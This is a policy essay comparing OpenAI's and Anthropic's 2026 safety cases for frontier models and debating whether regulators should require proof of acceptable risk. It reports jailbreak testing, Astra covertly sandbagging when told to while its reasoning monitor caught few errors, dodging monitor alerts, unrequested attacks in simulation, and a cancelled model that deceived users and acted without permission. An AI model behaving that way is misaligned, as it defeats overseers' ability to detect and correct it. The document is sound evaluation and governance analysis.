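| Astra refuses dangerous biology requests | It refused 82.9% of the requests it should refuse and allowed 95.3% of harmless ones | SecureBio |
| Attackers cannot easily get past all the layers | No jailbreak met OpenAI's criteria for severity | Four private organisations |
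| Astra does not attack systems unasked | It never attacked a planted decoy, which GPT-5.6 Sol attacked in about 55% of tests | OpenAI |
| The monitor notices sabotage | A monitor that saw everything caught nearly all of it, but Astra sometimes avoided the most urgent alert | OpenAI |

The 91.5% figure is for the model alone, so the whole system should do better. But OpenAI's attacking models wrote the prompts to defeat earlier models, so an attack designed for Astra might succeed more often. For the same reason, the comparison probably exaggerates the improvement over GPT-5.6 Sol.

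How much the other layers add depends on whether they fail together. Suppose the filter stops 95% of the dangerous answers that Astra gives. If its failures are independent of the model's, then

0.085 × 0.05 ≈ 0.4%

of jailbreak attempts get through. But if a disguise that fools the model also fools the filter half the time, about 4% get through, ten times as many. OpenAI was aware of the problem and trained Astra's biology refusals separately from its classifiers so that they would be less likely to share weaknesses. The published results don't settle how well this worked.

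The four private organisations could see which layer had blocked an attack, which ordinary attackers cannot, so their failure to find a serious jailbreak is good evidence that the safeguards are hard to break. The evidence would be stronger if OpenAI had reported how many attacks the organisations tried. In its own searches, OpenAI had access to Astra's reasoning and the internal safeguard rules, and it found new jailbreaks that produced help with exploits. It added fixes, but other attacks may remain.

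### Restricting the strongest features

Before the release, Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026) reported that OpenAI planned to give the advanced cyber features to a small group of testers first, then to other defenders through a vetted programme called Daybreak Blue.

OpenAI published figures for both kinds of access, and they may be the most informative in the system card. On tasks where defenders need a working demonstration of how to exploit a flaw, Astra completes 2.4% with ordinary safeguards and 92% with Daybreak Blue. The model plainly has the ability, so the safeguards explain the low figure. The EU Code requires a similar comparison in the Model Report.

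The requests in this test were apparently straightforward, so the 2.4% does not measure how often a determined attacker would succeed. The safety argument also depends on vetting, because the two figures are so far apart. Someone who takes over a vetted account gets a far more useful tool, so OpenAI requires individual members to turn on extra account security.

### What OpenAI kept back

The public account of Astra's safeguards is a summary of an internal Safeguards Report. OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group used the internal version when it recommended the release, and the company's leadership then judged the safeguards sufficient. OpenAI withheld details that might help attackers, including its biological attack scenarios (which it showed to selected outsiders) and the names of the browser and operating system that Astra had broken. That is a good reason for secrecy, but readers cannot tell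 whether the leadership saw stronger evidence than the public did or only more detail.

OpenAI reported that Astra's written reasoning reveals less about what the model is doing than its predecessor's did. When OpenAI told Astra to do badly on a test of dangerous knowledge and hide the fact, a monitor that read its reasoning caught fewer than 11% of the deliberate errors, compared with nearly all of GPT-5.6 Sol's. OpenAI concluded that if Astra tried to underperform covertly, "we would likely be unable to catch it reliably".

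This matters because OpenAI still argues that Astra is unable to help experts create dangerous new pathogens. Astra scored below OpenAI's thresholds on all four current tests of that ability. On one of them, predicting how well bat coronaviruses enter the cells of different mammals, its best score was 0.45, against a threshold of 0.75. OpenAI chose that threshold after internal discussion and a survey of 14 outside experts, and admitted that the choice was difficult. These low scores support OpenAI's argument only if Astra did not fail deliberately. The monitoring tests show that Astra can hide deliberate failure when told to, but they do not show that it does so unprompted.

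SecureBio's results also add to concerns about biological risk. A version of Astra that did not refuse biological requests gave the first answer SecureBio had seen earn full marks on a test of evading DNA screening, although SecureBio's experts doubted that the method would be practical.

OpenAI justified the release despite the weaker monitoring by pointing to Astra's good behaviour in alignment tests. Outside evaluations gave this argument limited support. AISI had seen Astra carry out unrequested attacks in simulation. Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, had three days with Astra and found little misbehaviour. But at the highest reasoning setting, about half of the samples contained a remark that Astra might be in a test, so Apollo did not consider the low rate of misbehaviour substantial evidence either way.

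OpenAI promises not to accept a further loss of monitoring "beyond a limit" without new ways to show that a model is aligned, but it gives no figure for the limit.

### Which duties the Astra documents answer

In California, the system card can serve as the transparency report that SB 53 required for Astra, and it covers the main subjects the Act lists. Because OpenAI's framework is binding there, the finding that safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk has some legal weight. But to show a breach, the Attorney General would have to establish what "sufficiently" requires.

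Under the EU Code, OpenAI had to give the AI Office a Model Report. The report is not public, so outsiders cannot tell whether it contains the withheld evidence. New York's RAISE Act was not yet in force. OpenAI said in August that it would work with government agencies on testing, but the release did not need approval from any authority in Europe or the United States.

The finding also creates a problem under the Code that OpenAI's public documents do not address. Critical appears to be the top level in the Preparedness Framework. If so, OpenAI needs a new cyber tier above it to meet the Code's rule about unreached tiers. Its strongest tests are of little help in defining one, since Astra scored 100% on one public test of exploit writing even at the lowest reasoning setting that OpenAI tried. (OpenAI suspects that the model had seen some of the answers.)

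### Two claims about Claude Opus 5.5

Anthropic sorts chemical and biological capabilities into two levels. A model has CB-1 capabilities if it could meaningfully help someone with a basic technical background make a known weapon. It has CB-2 capabilities if it could replace the rare experts whose scarcity holds back the development of new weapons. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Opus 5.5 treats the model as having the first but not the second, so the company has to defend the release with two different arguments:

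| | Known weapons (CB-1) | New weapons (CB-2) |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's position | Treats the model as capable | Judges that it falls short |
| Kind of argument | Safeguards | Inability |
| Main support | The same expanded biological safeguards as on Claude Fable 5 and Fable 5.1 | Results only modestly different from those of Claude Mythos 5.1, including several of the same weaknesses |
| What could defeat it | A reliable jailbreak, or a filter that lets too much through | Users who make up for the weaknesses, or an error about Mythos 5.1 |

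The safeguard claim refers back to an earlier model, whose safeguards have changed. *Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards* (Constantin, 2026) reported that in August Anthropic cut by about 85% the number of biology requests that Fable 5 blocked. Anthropic wanted to stop blocking harmless questions, but it continued to bar sensitive work such as virology and toxicology.

A cut of that size need not weaken protection much. Suppose the old filter blocked 1,000 requests, of which 20 were dangerous. If the new one blocks 150 and still catches all 20, the company has removed only false alarms. If it catches 15, a quarter of those dangerous requests now get through. The percentage of blocks removed is the same in both cases, so a reader would need test results for the new filter to tell them apart.

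*Claude Opus 5.5 cuts costs and adds safeguards for autonomous AI* (Help Net Security, 2026) reports that Anthropic reroutes most cybersecurity tasks to an older model, Claude Opus 4.8. This safeguard itself relies on an inability argument, because it protects people only to the extent that the older model is too weak to do serious damage. Anthropic also set its cyber filters to block more than necessary for now, and said it had found no evidence of a critical-severity jailbreak.

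These outer layers matter because Opus 5.5 itself complies fairly readily with malicious requests. When tested as an agent without the production safeguards, it refused malicious security requests less often than any other model Anthropic compared.

### An inability argument by comparison

The claim about new weapons depends on Mythos 5.1, the version of Fable 5.1 that Anthropic gives only to vetted users. Three weeks earlier, in its *System Card* (2026) for those two models, Anthropic had judged "with some uncertainty" that Mythos 5.1 fell short of CB-2. The claim about Opus 5.5 is subject to that uncertainty and to further uncertainty about how Opus 5.5 compares with Mythos 5.1. If Anthropic were 90% sure about Mythos 5.1 and 95% sure that Opus 5.5 was not significantly more dangerous, it could be only about 86% sure of both (assuming the two judgments are independent).

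This comparison is a sensible way to save effort when two models are alike. But if a developer releases a new model every few weeks and repeats the comparison each time, modest differences may add up to a large one. OpenAI gave the same reason in 2025 for treating ChatGPT agent as dangerous.

In *Claude Opus 5*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz noticed the same pattern in Anthropic's July release. He accepted that a model similar to Mythos should get the same ratings as Mythos. He was more critical of the autonomy tests, which were saturated, and complained that Anthropic was relying on "vibes" and showed no sign of fixing this. He also asked why Fable needed stricter biology filters if Opus 5, which looked slightly better at virology, did not. By September Anthropic had given Opus 5.5 the stricter filters.

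MCNAIR's *Review of the CB risk determination in the Claude Mythos 5.1* examined the public evidence for the judgment about Mythos 5.1. The reviewers noted that the judgment depends on evaluations that need a lot of human work. As far as they knew, the newest automated test for CB-2 dated from May. Tests with human experts are probably the better measure of whether a model can replace an expert, but they are slow and expensive, so a developer that releases models often has a reason to rely on comparisons instead.

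Outside testing did not fill this gap, at least in public. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Opus 5.5* (2026) names METR and Frontier Design among the evaluators that tested the model before release. In its summary of the main risk findings, Anthropic cites outside tests for its conclusion that Opus 5.5 cannot automate AI research, but not for its conclusion about new weapons.

The card falls under the same legal duty as Astra's, and again no regulator had to approve the release. Anthropic says it tested the model under both its Responsible Scaling Policy and its Frontier Compliance Framework. Judging by its name, the framework is the document Anthropic uses to comply with laws such as SB 53. If so, a promise that appears only in the Responsible Scaling Policy may not be binding in California.

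Opus 5.5 probably could not use the Code's exemptions for models "similarly safe or safer" than Mythos 5.1 on every risk. Anthropic reports that Opus 5.5 matched or outperformed Mythos 5.1 on every cyber test in the system card, and the Code allows only very small gains.

### A threshold that changed

Anthropic also rewrote the CB-2 threshold, which Opus 5.5 had to stay below. According to *RSP v3.3 CB-2 Threshold Clarification* by ConductAtlas, which tracks changes in company policies, the threshold used to concern models that could assist "moderately resourced expert-backed teams". Under version 3.3 of the Responsible Scaling Policy, which Anthropic described with the release of Opus 4.8 in May, it instead concerns models that could substitute for world-leading specialists throughout the development of a new weapon.

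Anthropic calls this a clarification. The new wording is easier to test, but it may be harder for a model to meet. A model that saves a capable team a year of work without matching its best scientist would arguably have crossed the old threshold but could fall below the new one. Anthropic's reason for clearing Opus 5.5 was that the model's weaknesses limit its ability to replace scarce human expertise, which bears more directly on the new threshold than on the old one.

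Neither California nor the EU prevents such a change, as long as the developer reports it. OpenAI also replaced two of its tests for Critical biological capabilities in the Astra system card. In one case, some versions of the model had used a label in the test software to infer that exactly one of the five proteins in each question was correct. Developers need the freedom to replace tests like this because keeping a broken one would not have made the public safer.

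### The end of Anthropic's pledge to pause

The largest change came with version 3.0 of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, which took effect on 24 February 2026. Anthropic had previously pledged to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards. Under the new policy, it would no longer do so without a significant lead over a competitor. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026) attributed the change to Anthropic's wish not to slow its work.

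A serious argument for the new position is that if one company stops, others will still build the dangerous models, and the company that cared enough to stop will have less influence over how people build and use them. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, still wants safety practices to stay ahead of capabilities. But Help Net Security reports that he also presents careful pacing as a way to remain competitive with China, so he evidently does not think Anthropic can ignore its rivals.

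Transformer, a publication about AI policy, titled its account *The end of voluntary pauses* (2026). The main objection is that the condition frees Anthropic from its pledge to stop when a rival is close behind, which is when a company is most tempted to release an unsafe model. Every leading developer can make the same argument about the others, and each decides for itself whether its lead is significant.

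Developers still occasionally pause their work. OpenAI delayed parts of Astra's development in August while it improved its safeguards, but it decided for itself when to stop and when the new measures were good enough to resume.

The EU Code is stricter on this point than Anthropic's policy, because under the Code a rival's progress does not make a risk acceptable. The AI Office's July warning about "marginal-risk" clauses is consistent with this. California's law may have encouraged Anthropic to drop its pledge, since the law makes such pledges enforceable. Anthropic dropped the pledge less than eight weeks after the law took effect, though the timing may be a coincidence.

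### Risk Reports in place of the pledge

Version 3.0 also changed how Anthropic argues that its models are safe. According to *Section 2*, a summary of the risk evaluations for Claude Mythos Preview, the policy puts less weight on ruling capabilities in or out and more on an overall assessment of risk. Anthropic now publishes regular Risk Reports that cover all its models together. This approach suits a period when tests are saturated, but it leaves more to the company's judgment.

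Anthropic's August *Risk Report* (2026) comes closer to a safety case than either of the system cards. It divides its argument about misaligned models into eight numbered claims, including that the models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities and that Anthropic would probably limit the harm from misbehaviour it had not discovered. Critics can challenge each claim separately, and Anthropic lists its own doubts, including that models may recognise tests more often than it believes. The report also includes Claude's review of the assessment, which may catch mistakes but is hardly independent.

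After its models breached real organisations, Anthropic raised its estimate of the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment from "very low" to "low". It deserves credit for revising the estimate in response to evidence, but it did not attach a probability to either term. It released both Fable 5.1 and Opus 5.5 under the higher estimate.

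## Should the law require proof of acceptable risk or disclosure?

OpenAI and Anthropic decided for themselves that Astra and Opus 5.5 were safe enough to release. Some researchers think the law should make developers prove this to a regulator first, and both companies moved towards that view during 2026. Others would only require developers to publish what they do about risk, at least until there is better evidence about where to set a limit on that risk.

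### Unsafe until shown otherwise

*Safety cases for frontier AI*, by Marie Buhl and colleagues at the Centre for the Governance of AI, is one origin of the stricter proposal. They would assume that a system is unsafe unless its developer argues convincingly that it is safe enough. Such arguments, called safety cases, spread after accidents between the 1960s and 1980s, when critics objected that fixed design rules did not make companies examine the safety of a whole system. In nuclear power and petrochemicals, a regulator must approve a safety case before granting a licence.

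Wasil, Clymer and colleagues (2024), in *Affirmative safety*, also propose that the regulator, rather than the developer, set the limits. The regulator would list the kinds of risk and set a maximum probability for each, for example 1 in 100,000 for biological weapons. They compare this with American nuclear rules, under which a reactor's designers must show that they expect core damage less than once in 10,000 years. But they give no period for their own figure, and a limit per year is very different from a limit per model.

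OpenAI took up the idea after the Hugging Face attack. In *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published on 28 September 2026, it wrote that "structured safety documentation should be required" before a developer continues any frontier training run that uses reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards for good results. Ideally the documentation would amount to a safety case, but OpenAI called this an "aspirational north star" and conceded that such arguments are harder to make rigorous for AI than for aircraft or reactors. Earlier that month, its head of global affairs had called for mandatory national safety rules based on capability (Lehane, 2026, *The AI policy window is open. We need to act*).

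OpenAI's proposal would apply during training, earlier than most duties in the American state laws. But it mainly concerns what a model might do on its own, such as escaping from a test environment. A developer could make an excellent safety case about such behavior without showing that its filter stops someone who wants help poisoning people.

### Disclosure first

When Governor Newsom vetoed SB 1047, he objected to its focus on the largest models and to its strict standards for "even the most basic functions" of a large system, whether or not anyone used it in a high-risk setting (Newsom, 2024, *SB 1047 Veto Message*). He wanted rules based on "empirical evidence and science" that could keep pace with the technology. He also agreed that California could not wait for a catastrophe before acting.

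His point about basic functions suits a narrow product better than a general-purpose model. People can ask a chatbot for recipes, but they can also ask it about viruses, so its ordinary uses are a poor guide to the harm it could do.

Newsom proposed that the computer scientist Fei-Fei Li lead a group of researchers to develop new guardrails. Li had opposed SB 1047 because she thought it would harm American innovation, according to Fortune (2024). The experts Newsom convened published *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) the following June and summed up their approach as "trust but verify". Their recommendations included transparency, reports of harmful events and adaptive thresholds, according to National Law Review's *California AI Policy Report Outlines Proposed Comprehensive Regulatory Framework* (2025). They found that developers disclosed too little about their training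 data, internal safety tests and efforts to reduce risk, according to the law firm Fisher Phillips.

The history of saturated tests supports caution about writing test-based limits into law. If California had passed a law in 2024 barring the sale of any model that beat expert virologists on a written test, it would have barred Claude Sonnet 3.7 by May 2025. Yet the later laboratory trial by Hong and colleagues found no clear evidence that newer models helped novices. The trial was too small to prove those models harmless, but legislators would have chosen a poor limit and might have found it hard to change.

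### Who should lose when tests are inconclusive?

The burden of proof matters less than people sometimes assume if everyone agrees on the risk. Suppose everyone puts the chance that a new model could really help a novice make a virus at 20%, and no further test will change that figure. Four possible rules would treat the model like this:

| What someone has to prove | Who has to prove it | Result at 20% |
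|---|---|---|
| The model is more likely than not dangerous | The regulator | Release |
| The model is more likely than not harmless | The developer | Release |
| The chance that it is dangerous is above 1% | The regulator | No release without safeguards |
| The chance that it is dangerous is below 1% | The developer | No release without safeguards |

When experts roughly agree on the risk, the legal limit decides the result, whichever side has the burden of proof. But if one expert puts the risk at 0.1% and another at 40%, neither side can prove whether it is above or below a 1% limit, so the side with the burden loses. Developers whose models have saturated the tests are usually in this position.

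One reason to place the burden on developers is that the two possible mistakes are unequal. Suppose it costs the public $2 billion to wait three months for a new model, while releasing a dangerous model without safeguards would cause an expected $100 billion in damage. Waiting is then worthwhile if the chance of danger is above

2 ÷ 100 = 2%.

A regulator who had to show that danger was more likely than not could act only if the probability of danger exceeded 50%. The figures are invented, but the gap would remain large with most plausible ones. Developers also have the unrestricted model, the test records and most of the expertise.

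Developers would only have to show that the remaining risk was acceptable, and safeguards would count towards this. OpenAI and Anthropic already claim to have satisfied themselves that the remaining risk is acceptable. One objection is that a strict rule might hold back useful models for ever, because nobody can prove a negative. That would be decisive if developers had to prove that a model lacked dangerous capabilities.

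The objection is stronger for developers that publish their models' parameters, because users can remove most protections. If such a developer could not exclude a dangerous capability, it might have no way to prove that the risk is acceptable. That would hurt researchers who rely on downloadable models. Requiring proof still seems justified for help with biological weapons, since nobody can recall a model once people have copied it, but the harm to researchers is a reason to keep the list of covered dangers short.

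### Could a developer prove that its safeguards meet a limit?

Very low limits are beyond direct testing. To show with 95% confidence that fewer than 1 attack in 100,000 succeeds, testers would have to make about

ln(20) × 100,000 ≈ 300,000

attacks without a single success. Even then they would have measured the failure rate of the safeguards against their own attacks. Wasil and colleagues would limit the chance of a disaster, which also depends on how many people try and what they can do with the answers.

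Nuclear engineers estimate the probability of rare accidents by combining the failure rates of parts such as pumps and valves, for which they have long records. AI companies have only short records for their filters, which, unlike pumps, face attackers who look for new ways to break them. A developer that claimed today to meet a limit of 1 in 100,000 would be guessing.

Regulators could still set a limit without relying on such a figure. *Safety cases for frontier AI* describes a common arrangement with three bands of risk. Companies may not run risks in the top band, must adopt every reasonable safeguard against those in the middle band, and need do nothing more about those in the bottom band. This would suit a model if experts cannot estimate its danger to within a factor of 100. A regulator could place the model in the middle band without settling its exact risk, and ask why the company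 does not close the accounts of users who ask suspicious questions.

Another option is to set a threshold for something testers can measure, such as how long experts take to find a universal jailbreak. Buhl and her co-authors accept indirect measures like this for early safety cases. Regulators would have to vary the tests, however, so that developers could not simply prepare for them.

Models that may hide their abilities require different evidence. Wasil and colleagues suggest giving a developer up to 100 models that behave identically in a test, some trained to disobey when unobserved. The developer would have to identify the models trained to disobey by examining their internal workings. If it failed, a regulator should give little weight to its claim that a low score means a model lacks an ability. OpenAI, which doubts that it could reliably catch Astra underperforming on purpose, might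 well struggle with this exercise.

In 2024 Buhl and her co-authors warned decision-makers not to rely on safety cases until the methods were more robust. They also thought developers should not release sufficiently dangerous models until an adequate safety case was possible. A regulator who followed both pieces of advice would have to refuse every such model for now. This position is consistent, but it amounts to a moratorium, and legislators should adopt it only if they intend one.

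Some people want a moratorium or a ban. Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn* (2026) quotes Greg Casar, the sponsor of the House bill against superintelligence, as saying "we must ban AI too powerful for humans to control". A strict approval rule would have the same effect as his ban for as long as nobody could demonstrate that such a system is safe.

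### Could officials judge the argument?

A safety case makes the developer, which knows the system best, responsible for finding good safeguards. But officials must then judge a long, technical and partly secret argument, and two reviewers may disagree about it. They can check a fixed rule, such as "screen every conversation about biology", much more easily. *Safety cases for frontier AI* also warns that regulators who never have to specify good practice may develop less expertise and depend more on the industry.

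The EU is already short of reviewers, with 36 people to evaluate models, even though it doesn't have to approve them before release. A few skilled reviewers could still handle the strongest models if the law exempted the rest. They could also turn the best safety cases into fixed rules for later models with similar abilities, as Buhl and her co-authors suggest. For instance, if three developers showed that account bans greatly reduced successful jailbreaks, a regulator could require all developers to ban accounts for jailbreaking and spend its time on newer problems.

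Legislators could also require developers to submit safety cases but wait a year or two before giving the regulator the power to reject them. Officials could use that time to practise assessing full arguments and their evidence, which published summaries do not provide. However, dangerous models would keep reaching the market while the officials learned.

Disclosure also requires expertise from regulators, because a report on a filter is of little use to an official who cannot judge the quality of the attacks used to test it.

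### Would approval become a formality?

A safety case meant to prove acceptable risk might give false assurance. Safety engineers have criticised safety cases in other industries for this, because good ones are hard to write and review. Practitioners mostly consider them effective, but *Safety cases for frontier AI* acknowledges that there is little empirical evidence of this.

Amodei prefers the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which certifies aircraft in the United States, as a model for AI regulation (The Decoder). But the FAA had delegated much of the Boeing 737 MAX's certification to Boeing employees, and two crashes of the aircraft in 2018 and 2019 killed 346 people.

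OpenAI's guidelines contain some useful protections against automatic approval. According to 卜 in *OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则*, a second team member looks for flaws in the safety case and writes a dissenting report, which the training team has to answer. Senior leaders, including the chief scientist and the head of safety, then review the case, and any of them can veto the run. If nobody responds in time to a high-priority safety alert, training pauses automatically. In *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz doubted that these measures would be enough, but thought OpenAI would be "miles ahead" of current practice if it fully carried them out.

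OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) reports that the company has introduced safety cases and requires a safety review before a model moves to the next stage. The company's advisory group may review the decisions, and a committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board may oversee them. Everyone with a veto works for OpenAI, so a regulator could borrow the practice of writing a dissenting report but have an outsider write it.

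*Clear, Compelling Arguments* criticises research on AI alignment for rarely treating a safety case as a tool for managing hazards throughout a system's life. A developer that writes one only to win approval has little reason to look at it again. If a model depends on safeguards, the law should therefore make its approval lapse when someone breaks them. OpenAI's guidelines contain a roughly equivalent rule, which requires the company to be ready to pause related training runs when a new flaw may invalidate the safety case.

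### What disclosure can change

Disclosure has had some effect. The Midas Project could accuse OpenAI of breaking its framework over GPT-5.3-Codex only because the company had published the framework and a system card. California also drew on published claims in its lawsuit after the Hugging Face attack. Disclosure did not stop a release in either case.

Supporters might reply that companies hold models back without a legal limit, but a company has less commercial reason to do so over a flaw that customers are unlikely to notice, such as a biology filter that fails against a few determined attackers. In September OpenAI cancelled the release of GPT-6.1 Astra because it deceived users about its actions more than its predecessor did and went ahead on tasks without permission. A model that lies to its customers is a bad product, and Sam Altman, the company's chief executive, described the cancellation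 as a normal business decision about a model that would not have been good for users, according to Mowshowitz.

Disclosure rules can also fail to produce disclosure. LawAI's *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting—If We’re Lucky* notes that OpenAI did not report one incident in May 2026, and has not said whether it told the AI Office about its agents' breach of an Australian government health portal in June. This may be partly because it is unclear which incidents the law covers. Clearer definitions and a penalty large enough to deter non-reporting would help.

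Some of the best-known supporters of disclosure laws now want the law to require more than disclosure. In a June 2026 essay, Amodei wrote that safety advocates had backed transparency laws partly because these "felt like all that was possible". Anthropic's *Policy on the AI Exponential* calls transparency alone "no longer sufficient". Senator Wiener had made a similar complaint after the veto of SB 1047, calling voluntary promises unenforceable. SB 53 partly addressed this by making published promises binding, but it left developers free to promise little.

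### Incumbents, start-ups and China

Brivael Le Pogam, co-founder of the video start-up Argil, objects that large developers would write the rules and use them to keep competitors out. He also complains that Amodei would give officials power over AI without explaining who would control the officials (Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026)).

Some evidence supports the first complaint. According to Mowshowitz, Google, OpenAI and Anthropic plan to set up a safety standards body early in 2027. Anthropic has also drafted a federal bill that would override some state AI laws, as Politico revealed in October. The leak put the company on the defensive (Gold, 2026, *Anthropic’s leaked AI bill sparks backlash*).

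Requiring proof would also burden small companies more than large ones. If a safety case with outside testing costs $20 million, that is 0.1% of revenue for a company that takes in $20 billion and 20% for one that takes in $100 million. Exempting the smaller company would be a mistake, because its model may be just as dangerous, as Newsom pointed out in his veto. The state could pay for its tests instead. Few start-ups would need this help, because few can afford to train a frontier model.

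Le Pogam's worry about officials is reasonable, but officials already have some of this power. In June the American government forced Anthropic to cut off foreign users, and it published no standard and gave no detailed reasons. A law that stated a limit, required written reasons and gave a right of appeal would restrain officials more than the present arrangement does.

Strict rules might also push releases elsewhere. Lawmakers can reduce this by regulating every model sold in their jurisdiction, wherever the company is based. But if California did this, a company could withhold a model there and sell it in other states. Californians would lose the product and still be exposed to a virus that someone made with it elsewhere, so a national or international limit would work much better.

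President Trump argues for milder rules because he thinks China could catch up, according to InfoCom's *Ο επικεφαλής της Anthropic προτείνει όρια στην εκπαίδευση μοντέλων* (2026). In response, Amodei proposes blocking exports of chips and chipmaking equipment to China, so that American companies have time to be careful. Export controls would not remove the downloadable models that already exist. AISI found that the leading ones are only four to seven months behind closed models in cyber skills, so a strict limit might give defenders less than a year. That is still enough time to repair a lot of software, though probably not to prepare for a new virus.

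Competition is another argument for binding rules. OpenAI cites the cost of pausing its own training in September as a reason for common standards, under which a careful company would not fall behind its rivals (Anews' *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control* (2026)).

### Designs in between

Several designs ask for more than disclosure without making every developer seek approval. They would treat a model that might help a novice make a virus in different ways:

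| Design | What would happen to the model | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| The developer sets a limit and the regulator can reject it | The developer defends its limit and safeguards, and releases the model unless the regulator objects | At first the regulator has few other limits to compare it with |
| Approval only above a capability level | The developer needs approval, provided the law counts serious doubt as reaching the level | Developers gain by denying doubt |
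| Liability | The developer releases the model and pays if victims prove that it caused harm | The damage may exceed everything the company owns |
| Mandatory outside testing | Outsiders attack the safeguards and report the results | Weak results may have no consequences |

The EU Code comes close to the design in the top row, but a developer can release a model without the AI Office first accepting its limit. A power to reject limits before release would let the Office compare them across companies. If one developer required its safeguards to resist experts for ten hours and another for 100, the Office could ask the first to explain why it chose the lower number. After a few such decisions, developers would have a fairly good idea of the minimum the Office would accept.

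Both leading companies support, at least in outline, requiring approval for models above a capability level. Amodei has suggested checkpoints at which a developer would need evidence of specific safety properties before training a model further or releasing it, according to NDTV Profit's *A 90-Day Wait Before AI Can Build Better AI*. On 30 November Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, proposed that developers demonstrate sufficient safeguards before they cross agreed thresholds. They did not specify who would enforce this or what governments would do (InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026)).

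OpenAI would base the thresholds partly on perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts the next piece of text. Such a general measure could remain useful after a virology test saturates, but it would not show whether a model was good at virology. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, admits that the figures are hard to compare between laboratories and miss gains from step-by-step reasoning. Outsiders cannot verify the figures OpenAI has published. A law could use perplexity to decide which models need close examination, but not to decide which are safe.

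If a developer needed approval whenever there was serious doubt about a capability, it would have a reason to stop admitting doubt. Precautionary classification now requires little of a company beyond the safeguards it chooses, but under such a rule it could delay a product by months. Outside testers would therefore have to decide whether the doubt remained.

Liability lets the developer decide whether to release a model but makes the developer pay for mistakes. A safety case could help a court decide whether the developer had been negligent. But a company worth $50 billion that contributed to $500 billion in damage could pay at most a tenth of it, so lawsuits would deter it too little. Victims of a biological attack would also have to show that the attacker had used the model and that it had made a difference. Liability works better as an addition to other rules. According to InfoCom, Amodei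 would keep companies liable even when they comply with new safety laws.

The effect of mandatory outside testing depends on what officials may do with the results, and Anthropic's proposals differ on this. Its June framework would let an agency block models that pose unacceptable risk, according to The Decoder. Under the narrower draft bill that Politico obtained, the government could block a model only if it posed a foreseeable, imminent risk of more than $1 billion in damage or more than 50 deaths or serious injuries (Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026)). Developers could pay their evaluators as long as the payment did not depend on the results.

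Like the FRONTIER Act's emergency power, this would almost certainly not stop a model that might help a novice. On 30 November, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) proposed a stronger rule, under which officials could block training or release when a model's capabilities passed set levels and its safeguards had not kept up. The government would have to show only that the safeguards were too weak for the model's capabilities, and no longer that a disaster was close.

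Amodei's rule still needs a way to handle capabilities that tests can neither confirm nor exclude. Legislators could require officials to treat a model as having any listed capability that its developer cannot exclude. The developer would then have to show that its safeguards had withstood a minimum number of hours of attack by testers chosen by the regulator. The regulator would have to raise that minimum as attackers improved.
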